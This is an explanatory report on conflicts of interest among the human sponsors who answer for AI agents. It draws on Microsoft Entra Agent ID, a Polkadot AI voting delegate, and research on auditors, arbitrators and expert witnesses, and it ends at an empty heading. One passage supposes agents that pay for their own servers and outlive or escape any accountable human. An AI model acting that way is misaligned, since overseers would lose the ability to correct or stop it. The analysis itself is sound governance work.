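# Conflicts of Interest in the Human Sponsors of AI Systems

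## What a human sponsor does and where the role exists

A human sponsor is a named person who must answer for an AI system's conduct in an institution's decisions, and who can object to the system or have it stopped. Most of these systems are AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human intervention. An agent might draft a rule for a public body, vote in an online organisation or request access to a company's records. If it does harm, there is no official to question or discipline, so the sponsor answers for it instead.

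The arrangement depends on the sponsor's willingness to find fault. The developer, the company that builds or sells the system, gains when the institution approves the system or keeps using it. A sponsor may own shares in the developer, have worked there, or hope to work there. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could bias the sponsor's judgement, whether or not it has. No published study seems to have measured such conflicts among AI sponsors. The evidence comes from similar roles, such as company auditors, credit-rating analysts and the firms that vouch for companies joining a stock exchange, and it applies to AI sponsors only as far as their situations match.

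In a 2025 paper summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. The law can tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or it can make the agent a legal person with assets that can be used to pay a court judgment. Sponsorship belongs to the first way, but a sponsor must do more than appear in a register. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a national identity layer for agents in China. A person passes an identity check once, then deliberately links each agent by registering its cryptographic key and accepting a credential. Others can then find the person after something has gone wrong, but the linking step doesn't require the person to have read what the agent was about to do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a "Designated Human Accountability Owner" for every AI identity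 who is accountable in substance as well as in form, which is closer to a sponsor's role.

### Sponsor, owner, operator, guardian, auditor

One person can hold several of these roles, which is where much of the confusion starts.

- An owner has rights over the system, usually including the right to change, sell or delete it. In company IT departments the word often means the technical administrator.
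- An operator runs the system and keeps it working.
- A guardian manages the system's affairs for the system's own benefit, much as a board of directors owes its duty to the corporation.
- An auditor examines the system or its records from outside and reports on them, but does not answer for its conduct between examinations. Independent AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or faults, are auditors in this sense.

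A sponsor's duty is to the institution that receives the system's proposals. Unlike a guardian, whose job includes arguing the agent's case, a sponsor has to test a proposal before arguing for it.

### Sponsors in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

The sponsor role exists in Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which companies use to register and control the AI agents on their networks. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity (in effect, the agent's account) and for each blueprint, the template for creating such identities. The sponsor is a business representative who decides whether the company still needs the agent, requests access on its behalf and gives the business reason for that access. In a security incident, the sponsor may judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected and authorise its suspension. An optional owner handles technical work such as managing credentials. An agent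 can also have a manager, who requests access for it but cannot change or delete it.

The sponsor can disable the agent, delete it in a recoverable way and change its sponsors, but cannot alter its settings. One passage in Microsoft's documentation also lets sponsors re-enable a disabled agent, but another reserves that power for owners. Microsoft does not list reading the agent's individual outputs among the sponsor's duties. Entra sponsors oversee the agent's access and whether it is still needed, which is a narrower job than taking responsibility for each proposal an agent puts to a committee.

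According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, a signed-in user who creates an agent identity through an application becomes its sponsor by default if they name no one else. Microsoft exempts users with Agent ID administrator roles because it does not want to make them responsible for large numbers of agents. When an application creates the identity with no user present, the creating service must name a sponsor. Microsoft adds that creators often sponsor agents they have not yet published, while sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them.

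A creator who leaves the sponsor field blank can therefore become responsible for overseeing their own work. This is a conflict of interest even if no money is involved, because suspending the agent would mean suspending their own project. That may be harmless for an unpublished test agent, but it matters more if the creator is still the sponsor when the agent starts to affect other people.

Microsoft's rules define who can be a sponsor by account type, allowing individual users, including guests, and certain groups. A guest can come from outside the organisation, and these rules don't prevent the guest from being an employee of the developer. One identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's rights. When so many people share the role, it is hard to say which of them is accountable.

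If a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to their manager. This keeps a human in the role, but the new sponsor comes from the same reporting line, and a manager whose department bought the agent may have their own reasons to keep it running.

### The Polkadot proposals of 2025

Polkadot is a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and rules, and can delegate their votes to others. In 2025 one of the delegates was an AI system called MAGI-V0, later known as Cybergov. Karim, who was building it, applied to run it as a delegate in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*. Three language models read each proposal. One is instructed to favour long-term growth, another the health of the treasury and the developer community, and the third security. The system votes yes or no only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. Karim asked for no pay. He promised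 to "act solely as the executor" of the system's votes and said that any deviation would be a public breach of the experiment's principles.

The application succeeded. Karim reports in *Cybergov V0* that the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot's development, delegated voting power to the system. He also reports that he does not intervene from the time the system fetches a proposal until it posts the rationale for its vote. People who think a vote was mistaken can request a new one on a public tracker. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* lists 12 delegates in that cohort, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*, Internoun also put forward an AI agent it had built, GoverNoun, for the same cohort.

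Karim built and operated Cybergov, and he was the human whose name was on it. His promise not to interfere was sensible because voters would otherwise suspect him of secretly casting his own votes through the system. But it also left the system without a sponsor, since the only person in a position to object had promised not to. A forum member noticed this problem early and asked whether there was an override in case critical information came out after the vote.

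Two proposals that September would have regulated such arrangements. Both list a company, Clawbird Pty Ltd, as their author. Luke Schoen, a researcher there, had earlier posted a draft for discussion under the username ltfschoen, in *Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol for Algorithmic Delegates*, but nobody commented on it.

Referendum 1754, the *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol*, proposed that delegates using AI recuse themselves from votes on AI oversight, their own funding or status, the programme that had given them their votes, and systems for detecting conflicts of interest. Recusal is mandatory in the proposal's summary, but in the operative text delegates only "should consider recusal". Referendum 1755, the *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*, would have required disclosure of financial and operational relationships along the whole chain from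 token holder to final voter. AI delegates would also have had to disclose whether a human could override them, under what conditions, and how often one had done so.

Neither passed. Polkassembly, which archives Polkadot's votes, lists the first as "Rejected" and the second as "Timed Out". Le Nexus, a voting delegate, opposed the first as needless bureaucracy and preferred the standards for AI voters already set by Karim, the operator they would bind. It complained that the second was hard to read and did not make clear how it differed from the first. One delegate's comments cannot explain a whole vote, and they are little evidence of whether disclosure would have worked.

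Both texts would have exposed the interests of the people behind an AI voter, but they would not have created sponsors either, because they would have given no one a duty to test the AI's votes. There is little else to learn from in this field. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated work on AI participation in governance.

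### When no sponsor exists, or the sponsor disclaims control

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticize sponsorship most directly, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They ask whether the law could simply require every legally operating AI to have an identifiable, responsible human or corporation as its owner or guardian. They call this the "proxy" or "sponsor" solution and think it insufficient for two reasons.

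Sometimes nobody can find the person responsible for an agent. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers can outlive its owner, and a living owner can hide behind shell companies or a decentralised network. In other cases the responsible person is known but argues that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. The owner then keeps the benefits while third parties bear the risk. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the law will need some default status for the agent itself. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach.

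The first objection seems right for agents at large on the internet, but it is much weaker inside an institution that controls who can take part. A committee can refuse any proposal that lacks a living, named sponsor, so if the sponsor dies or disappears, the agent cannot get a proposal considered until someone else takes over. Entra's automatic transfer of sponsorship to a manager is a mild version of this rule, and Microsoft also offers customers a way to identify "orphaned agents" that have lost their accountable human. Leibo and colleagues themselves discuss making registration a condition for taking part in the economy, and in one of their designs the registrar would check that another party had accepted the duty to monitor the agent. The committee still cannot control what the agent does outside the institution.

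California has answered part of the second objection by statute. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, says the rule applies from 1 January 2026. Defendants may still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a sponsor could argue that the fault was not foreseeable. It is also unclear whether someone who only reviews and forwards a proposal has "used" the system.

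An institution can avoid much of this dispute by holding sponsors responsible for their own act, which was to send on a file they had read or should have read. They are responsible for that whether or not they controlled the agent's reasoning, because the signature was their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that human accountability alone will not be enough, even when the humans are solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, and that the law will sometimes need to act against the agent as well. That is a reason to add other measures to sponsorship, but it does not weaken the case for having a sponsor.

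### The powers a sponsor needs

A person can fairly answer only for what they had the means to notice and prevent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as the ability to act autonomously and stay attentive. For a sponsor, the first three conditions come down to four practical things:

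- information: the full proposal, the data behind it, the agent's known weaknesses and the record of earlier objections;
- time to read all this before the decision;
- the right to object in writing, with the proposal on hold until someone responds;
- the right to stop the agent without asking the developer.

The European Union's AI Act includes parts of this list for systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, or stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it must assign overseers with the necessary skills and competence.

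Taking away overseers' power to change an outcome also seems to weaken their sense of their own part in it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding about perceptions does not show that such overseers catch fewer faults, but it does suggest that an institution should not expect its sponsors to feel very responsible if they have no veto.

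It is harder to ensure that overseers have fitting intentions. *Design Considerations* concedes that designers may be unable to prevent people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Several industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that overseers' incentives may put business interests ahead of ethical concerns, and the same study notes that the AI Act does not specify how independent an overseer must be. Leibo and colleagues recount that Albania's government claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement as part of its anti-corruption reforms. The idea appeals because people assume that a machine lacks the relationships and interests that a human sponsor has.

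### A running example

In an invented example, a state agency runs 12 AI agents, all from one developer. The agents propose changes to the agency's rules, and each may submit its proposals to a rule committee only through its own sponsor. Each sponsor earns $60,000 a year and can forward a proposal, return it with an objection or suspend the agent. The example leaves open who pays the salary because the possible safeguards differ on that point.

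Each agent produces 200 proposals a year, and 20 of them have a serious defect that a careful reader would find. For the agency as a whole:

| | Per sponsor | All 12 sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals a year | 200 | 2,400 |
| Seriously defective | 20 | 240 |
| Sponsors' pay | $60,000 | $720,000 |

The agency's sponsors therefore cost $300 per proposal. Out of 200 proposals a year, a careful sponsor returns 20 and forwards 180. A sponsor who signs everything is still right nine times in ten, because 180 of the 200 are sound. The committee can see that one sponsor objected 20 times and the other never did, but it cannot tell from that alone whether the second sponsor was careless or had been given a better agent.

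## How financial ties turn a sponsor into a facilitator

A facilitator is a sponsor who works to get the system's proposals accepted instead of testing them. Hardly anyone takes the job intending to become one, but a financial tie to the developer can bring it about in four ways:

- selection: the developer picks agreeable people;
- incentive: the sponsor loses money by objecting;
- unconscious bias: the sponsor sincerely reads doubtful evidence too kindly;
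- familiarity: the sponsor comes to see the system's success as their own.

Fixing one conflict of interest can leave others in place. For example, if the developer chose a sponsor for being easy to please, making that sponsor sell their shares doesn't fix that problem.

The evidence on these routes comes from arbitrators, auditors, expert witnesses and volunteers in laboratories. Like AI sponsors, they make judgements for which someone with a stake in the outcome either has a say in choosing them or pays them. The main difference is that most of the experiments asked for a few judgements in a single sitting, while a sponsor handles hundreds of proposals from one agent over several years.

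### Selection

A developer can get lenient oversight without pressuring anyone. It can check candidates' records in earlier posts, nominate those who rarely objected, and let the others' contracts lapse. The resulting sponsors may be honest people who happen to find few faults.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, measured this kind of selection in private arbitration between American investors and their brokers. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out a limited number of names. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike out those who leaned furthest against it, and leaning either way would not help an arbitrator get picked. In roughly 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019, industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. The firms were better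 at striking out arbitrators they didn't want, and their advantage shrank when the consumer had a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

The choice of arbitrator affects the award. An arbitrator who is one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Arbitrators are also paid only when they are selected for a case, so they have a reason to become people firms won't strike from the list. Using a model of this competition fitted to the data, Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that difference comes from firms choosing well from the existing pool, and the other 40% from the whole pool becoming more industry-friendly. Even a well-informed consumer can't avoid the second effect, because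 it applies to every arbitrator on the list. These estimates depend on a model, so they are less certain than the 50% figure.

Suppose that in the running example, half the candidates for the agency's 12 posts would catch all 20 serious defects a year, and the other half, the lenient ones, would catch only 10. With an even mix, the sponsors catch 180 of the 240 defects. If lenient candidates are 50% more likely to be chosen, as in the arbitration data, they fill 60% of the posts and the total falls to 168. If the developer alone makes the appointments and knows the candidates well, it can fill every post with lenient people, and the total falls to 120. Sponsors are more exposed to this kind of selection than arbitrators, because no opposing party strikes names from the list.

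People also select themselves by choosing which work to accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate defendants in death penalty cases, and for whom. Those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more likely to work only for the defence or the court, and more likely to refuse such cases altogether. No respondent would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. The refusals are more worrying for sponsorship, because if people who distrust AI agents decline to sponsor them, the remaining candidates will be friendlier than average towards the agents before the developer has chosen anyone.

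In the neighbouring field of AI auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The paper offers this as a design principle and does not test it.

### Incentive

Suppose one of the agency's sponsors expects four more years of fees at $60,000 a year, or $240,000 in all, and the developer decides whether to renew the contract. A sponsor who never objects has a 5% chance of losing the post. Objecting raises the chance to 30%. The expected cost of honesty is the added risk multiplied by the money at stake:

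(0.30 − 0.05) × $240,000 = $60,000

The sponsor gives up a full year's pay, on average, by objecting. If the sponsor also owns $100,000 of the developer's shares and the price falls 2% after the objection, the sponsor loses another $2,000. These figures are invented, but they show that a salary can give a sponsor a much stronger reason not to object than shares do.

| Tie to the developer | Value at stake | Effect of objecting | Expected cost |
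|---|---|---|---|
| Four more years of fees | $240,000 | Risk of non-renewal rises from 5% to 30% | $60,000 |
| Modest shareholding | $100,000 | Price falls 2% | $2,000 |
| Large shareholding | $5 million | Price falls 2% | $100,000 |

A conflict-of-interest rule that covers only shares would make this sponsor sell them. The sponsor would then pass the check, but $60,000 of the combined $62,000 in financial pressure would remain. Even if 20 objections in a year each cut the share price by a further 2%, the shares would lose about $33,000, still well below the $60,000.

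Shares can outweigh the fees when the holding is large or the share price could fall sharply. With a 2% fall, this happens once the holding passes $3 million, which is realistic for a founder or an early employee. A small holding can matter just as much in a start-up that depends on the agency's business. If one public objection could cut the start-up's value by 60%, a sponsor with $100,000 of its shares would risk losing $60,000 by objecting. A sensible rule would therefore measure how much the sponsor stands to lose by objecting, whatever the kind of tie.

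The calculation assumes that a sponsor who loses the post has no other earnings for four years. If they could quickly find work at $45,000 a year, they would lose only $15,000 a year, and the calculated cost of honesty would fall to $15,000. This is still more than seven times the loss on the modest shareholding. Sponsors with good alternatives can therefore afford to be more honest, which is a reason to avoid sponsors whose main income is the fee.

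A sponsor who hopes for a job with the developer also stands to lose money by objecting. If the job is worth an extra $200,000 and an objection cuts the chance of getting it from 20% to 5%, objecting costs the sponsor another $30,000 in expected income. The sponsor has nothing to declare, because no one has offered the job yet. Credit analysts who later joined companies they had rated were in a similar position.

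Raising the sponsor's pay can worsen the conflict of interest, even though it might attract careful people. If the developer still controls renewal, doubling the fee to $120,000 a year also doubles the income the sponsor risks by being honest. Egan and colleagues' arbitration model similarly estimates that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award to consumers by $45,000, because each appointment would be more worth competing for.

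Auditors seem to lose business by objecting. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, studied American audit offices that issued adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts reliable. Offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly, and the effect appeared among clients that had received no adverse opinion themselves. According to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, an earlier version of the study covered 885 offices over 13 years. It found that fees at offices that had reported a serious weakness grew about 8 percent less the next year than they otherwise would have, in addition to the fees lost when criticised clients left.

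Clients can also punish an auditor for a single disagreement. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes research by Eric Lohwasser on companies whose reported earnings fell just short of analysts' forecasts. A more permissive auditor might have let such a company meet the forecast.

These studies are observational, so slow-growing offices may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They also show what happens to auditors who object, but not whether auditors object less as a result. For sponsors, the finding about uncriticised clients suggests that the 5% and 30% in the example may leave out some of what is at stake, because a sponsor who objects to one developer's agent may lose work with other developers who hear about it. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they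 rate, face the same pressure.

### Unconscious bias

The sum above assumes that the sponsor sees the defect and decides whether to mention it, but many biased sponsors may never notice it. They read a proposal that rests on thin data, think of several reasons the data might be good enough, and forward the proposal in good faith. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual version of this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't know how far a conflict has compromised them.

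Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the idea in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but the difference was not statistically significant. The auditors had good reason to be wary of showing bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

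An eight-point gap is small for one person, but if sponsors hired by the developer let through an extra 8% of the agency's 240 defective proposals, the committee would receive about 19 more of them a year. This figure is only an illustration, because the auditors judged cases with no single right answer, while many defects are unambiguous.

The second experiment paid people to be accurate. Groups of four volunteers played a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. After reporting to their clients, the advisers each gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million set by a panel of eight professors. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers greatly underestimated their bias. They thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13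 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's result, and some could win up to $10 in future business if the client was pleased. The type of pay did not significantly affect the advisers' private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee favoured their own side, although they had nothing to gain by it. A fixed salary therefore does not remove this bias if the sponsor still feels they are working for the developer.

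This null result doesn't refute the $60,000 calculation, because the sums were tiny and the task lasted one session. The prospect of future business did change what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of advisers with that prospect simply endorsed the client's figure, compared with about half of the others. When they suggested a change, two-thirds of the time it moved the figure further in the client's favour. The evidence is thin, with just 56 advisers across the three pay schemes, but the behaviour closely resembles facilitation. A sponsor who hopes for renewal may send a proposal back many times and still only be helping the developer improve its case.

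A study of expert witnesses provides a stronger test, because the participants believed the work was real. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and Rufino paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The supposed prosecution experts gave higher risk scores, and Neal reports a gap of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so prior opinions can't explain the difference. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) adds that in follow-up surveys the experts recognised this bias in general but often not in themselves.

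At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has failed. In an earlier experiment, Ponemon had found that accountants valued a burnt inventory higher when the owner hired them than when the insurer did. Dawson and Reisch (2016), in *The Objectivity of Accountants’ Judgments*, repeated the experiment with students and found almost no difference, with valuations of $6.29 million for the owner and $6.24 million for the insurer. Offering a fee that depended on the outcome made no significant difference either. But the study provides little evidence about experienced professionals, because the researchers had to discard 103 of 222 responses, many because the answers made no sense, and they admit that the students may not have understood the task.

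A more careful study had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each received a letter saying that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. The hiring side had no significant effect on how credible they rated the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they called most important. Those hired by the defence leaned further towards evidence against the allegation. Both results were very close to the usual significance threshold, on opposite sides of it, so the contrast between them shouldn't be given much weight. Only one of two earlier projects using the same case materials and letters produced the bias, according to the study.

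Overall, the evidence supports a real effect that varies a good deal with the task and seems to be larger where there is more room for interpretation. In the research that Otzipka and Volbert review, the hiring side had more influence on a psychopathy checklist, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement, than on a more standardised scale. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* is consistent with this. A sponsor with ties to the developer will probably still catch a wrong total or a missing document, but is more likely to be lenient on questions such as whether a pilot study was big enough, where a committee most needs the sponsor's judgement.

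Asking people to think harder is a doubtful remedy. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a structured method in which they scored each piece of evidence against several competing explanations, but this made no significant difference to their ratings or choice of evidence.

### Familiarity

A sponsor who stays with one agent for years becomes involved in its work. They suggest better wording, warn the developer about what the committee dislikes, and defend proposals at meetings. The agent's record becomes partly their own, so objecting to a defect in the fourth year may mean admitting that they missed the same fault in the first three.

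Moore and colleagues describe two psychological mechanisms that would produce this. People tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done, to avoid feeling like hypocrites. They also more easily recall the arguments they have made for one side when they later try to be neutral. A sponsor who has argued for 50 of an agent's proposals may therefore find its good points easier to recall when trying to judge it impartially.

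Direct evidence that closeness to a client increases an adviser's bias is weak. In their third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every adviser the same flat fee and varied only how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Advisers again leaned towards their own side, but closeness made no significant difference, though those who never met their clients were somewhat less biased.

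A few minutes of conversation is too different from four years of joint work for this result to confirm or rule out the familiarity route. But advisers who never met their clients still sided with them, which suggests that keeping sponsors and developers from socialising would achieve little by itself.

### When reputation keeps sponsors honest

Many economists would object that this argument underrates reputation. A sponsor's signature is valuable only if people trust it. A sponsor who forwards bad proposals will eventually be found out and lose future work, so honesty is in the sponsor's long-run interest even if a particular developer dislikes it.

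The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that the largest audit firms change their behaviour after critical stories in the national press, especially towards clients with problems like those in the news. In a laboratory experiment in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had a personal interest in making one jar seem more valuable. The advisers gave less self-serving advice when clients could rate them, but only if they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest, which is a reason not to assume that a disclosure form is harmless.

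In that experiment, the clients did the rating, and they were the people bad advice would hurt. Strictness may improve an auditor's reputation with investors, but companies choose the auditor, and the slower growth that Cowle and Rowe found suggests that a reputation for strictness deters companies. Before relying on reputation, an institution should therefore ask whose opinion determines whether a sponsor is reappointed, because a sponsor who depends on the developer's opinion can build an excellent reputation by never objecting.

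In the running example, objecting adds 25 percentage points to the sponsor's risk of losing the post. Honesty would be the better financial choice only if signing everything added more than 25 points to that risk. That could happen if defects came to light within months and the agency checked who had signed. If defects took five years to appear, the sponsor would already have collected all four years of fees.

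Competition between sponsors can also help when both sides know the candidates well. In labour arbitration, unions and employers each strike out candidates who favour the other side, so arbitrators do best by staying near the middle. Egan and colleagues accept this argument for informed parties, but their results show the reverse when only one side is informed. A committee could benefit from this competition if it has an equal say in appointments and keeps a record of each sponsor's decisions and later outcomes, but probably not if it first meets each candidate at the interview.

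### When closeness helps

The other defence of close ties is that they bring knowledge that a completely detached overseer may lack. A sponsor who used to work for the developer may know where the agent tends to fail and which engineer to ring about it. Developers may also speak more freely to someone they trust, and fix a fault before the proposal reaches the committee. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists access as a persistent difficulty for outside examiners of AI systems, along with the risks that arise when a company selects, pays or employs its own auditors.

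This defence is right about information, but the sponsor can get it without depending on the developer for an income. The institution can require the developer to answer a sponsor's questions, and can hire former employees of a rival developer or engineers from a university. Closeness does the most good when the sponsor learns from the developer but someone else decides the sponsor's pay and reappointment.

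Cooperation is harder to judge from outside. Suppose one of the agency's sponsors receives 20 defective proposals in a year, gets 15 fixed informally, and returns the other five. A facilitator with the same 20 proposals spends the same hours making 15 of them sound more convincing, and also returns five. The committee sees five objections from each, and can tell the two apart only if the agency keeps the agent's original drafts and the sponsor's comments, so that a reviewer can check whether the defects were fixed or hidden.

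## Deciding who appoints and pays the sponsor

Whoever appoints a sponsor usually also pays them and decides whether to renew their contract, but an institution can separate these powers. In the running example, objecting had an expected cost of $60,000 for the sponsor because the developer controlled renewal. If the developer kept paying a fixed salary but the rule committee decided on renewal, an objection would no longer put the sponsor's fees at risk. Who can end the sponsor's appointment therefore matters more than who pays. Who pays still matters somewhat, because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured the side they worked for even on a flat fee.

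The last row of the table describes a pooled fund, in which a third party collects money from developers or the public and uses it to pay sponsors, so that no developer pays its own sponsor.

| Who appoints and pays | Who can dismiss the sponsor | Routes to facilitation that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Selection, incentive, unconscious bias and familiarity |
| The institution using the system | The institution | The same four, if the people choosing the sponsor want to keep the system |
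| A regulator | The regulator | Familiarity, and the other three if the regulator wants the system to succeed |
| A pooled fund, with assignment by lot | The fund, for misconduct | Familiarity, and incentive if the developer can offer side payments or a later job |

### Appointment by the developer

Stock exchanges in Hong Kong and London use a version of this arrangement. A company that wants to sell its shares to the public hires a bank or similar firm, also called a sponsor, to prepare it for the market and vouch for it. According to Swissinfo's *UBS fined and denied right to sponsor IPOs in Hong Kong*, a sponsoring bank normally earns higher fees than the other institutions involved but must guarantee that the information about the company is authentic. BloombergQuint adds that Hong Kong holds sponsors liable for the contents of the company's prospectus.

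In both cities, independence rules for sponsors cover ties such as shareholdings, but the company may still choose and pay its sponsor. That leaves the largest financial tie in place, so a lot depends on the regulator's willingness to punish bad work.

In 2019 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission fined four banks a record total of HK$786.7 million (about US$100 million). Charltons' *SFC Imposes Record Fines for Sponsor Failures* (2019) lists HK$375 million for UBS, HK$224 million for Morgan Stanley, HK$128 million for Merrill Lynch and HK$59.7 million for Standard Chartered. UBS also lost its licence to sponsor listings for a year.

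The sponsors failed at basic checks. China Forestry listed in 2009, and Yicai Global's *HK Stock Watchdog Fines Four IPO Sponsors USD102 Million* reports a failure to verify that the company's forests existed or that it had rights to them. Trading in its shares stopped 14 months after the listing, according to Private Banker International, and the company later ceased to exist. At Tianhe Chemicals, which listed in 2014, UBS asked unclear questions in an interview and did not follow up on the red flags the interview raised. Morgan Stanley interviewed ten of Tianhe's customers but broke the regulator's guidelines for such interviews. The regulator's statement, reposted in Opalesque's *SFC reprimands and fines Morgan Stanley and Standard Chartered Securities* (2019), discusses this breach under a heading about Tianhe's own involvement in the interviews.

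Research on expert witnesses suggests that people with a stake in the outcome go wrong mainly on matters of judgement. The Hong Kong cases show that paid sponsors can also miss simple facts, such as whether a forest exists. The fees may not have been the cause, since a busy or careless bank could make the same mistakes, and the cases don't show how common such failures are.

The punishments were also slow. The banks paid about five years after Tianhe's listing and ten years after China Forestry's. Mayer Brown's *Sponsors Beware* (2023) describes a later case in which the regulator fined Changjiang Corporate Finance HK$20 million for failures in six applications from 2015 to 2017 and banned it from sponsoring for at least a year. All six applications came before the 2019 fines, so the case doesn't show whether those fines deterred anyone.

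Fines would work even less well on individual AI sponsors because most individuals, unlike a bank, couldn't pay a large enough fine. Suppose the agency's sponsor has a 10% chance of paying a fine for signing everything. The fine would have to exceed $600,000, or ten years' pay, to outweigh the $60,000 expected cost of objecting, even before allowing for the delay.

Credit ratings are a second example. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and many charge the company or bank selling the debt. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank whose package did not get the top rating would take it to a more compliant agency.

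In 2011, Strobl and Xia tested the effect of payment by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the issuers and the other charged investors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not easily explain that pattern.

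Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. Griffin and Tang found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and that the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront for their ratings. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency next time. An AI sponsor paid a year in advance would be in the same position if the developer decided whether to renew the appointment.

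### Appointment by the institution

An institution that appoints its own sponsors takes the choice away from the developer. It also has a good reason to want defects caught, because it has to work under the rules it adopts. But by the time it appoints them, it has usually spent money on the system and reorganised work around it.

Suppose the agency has paid for its 12 agents three years in advance and moved its rule-drafting staff to other jobs. If a sponsor suspends one agent for six months, the agency loses 100 proposals it has already paid for. The manager who signed the contract has to explain the loss, and may prefer sponsors who cause fewer interruptions. All the routes from developer to facilitator can then reappear inside the agency, even if the developer does nothing.

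Raji and colleagues call an audit "second-party" when the auditee's contractual counterparty, or someone the counterparty hires, conducts it, as when a public body tests a system it is buying. They see an acute potential for conflicts of interest in these audits and in companies' audits of their own products.

The agency can reduce the problem by having the rule committee appoint the sponsors and by paying them from a budget that the purchasing department doesn't control. Dismissing a sponsor should require a committee vote and written reasons. This protection fails if one executive controls both budgets, or if the committee depends on the agents to get through its own work. For example, a committee that has promised 2,400 new rules in a year will not welcome 240 objections, even valid ones.

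### Appointment by a regulator

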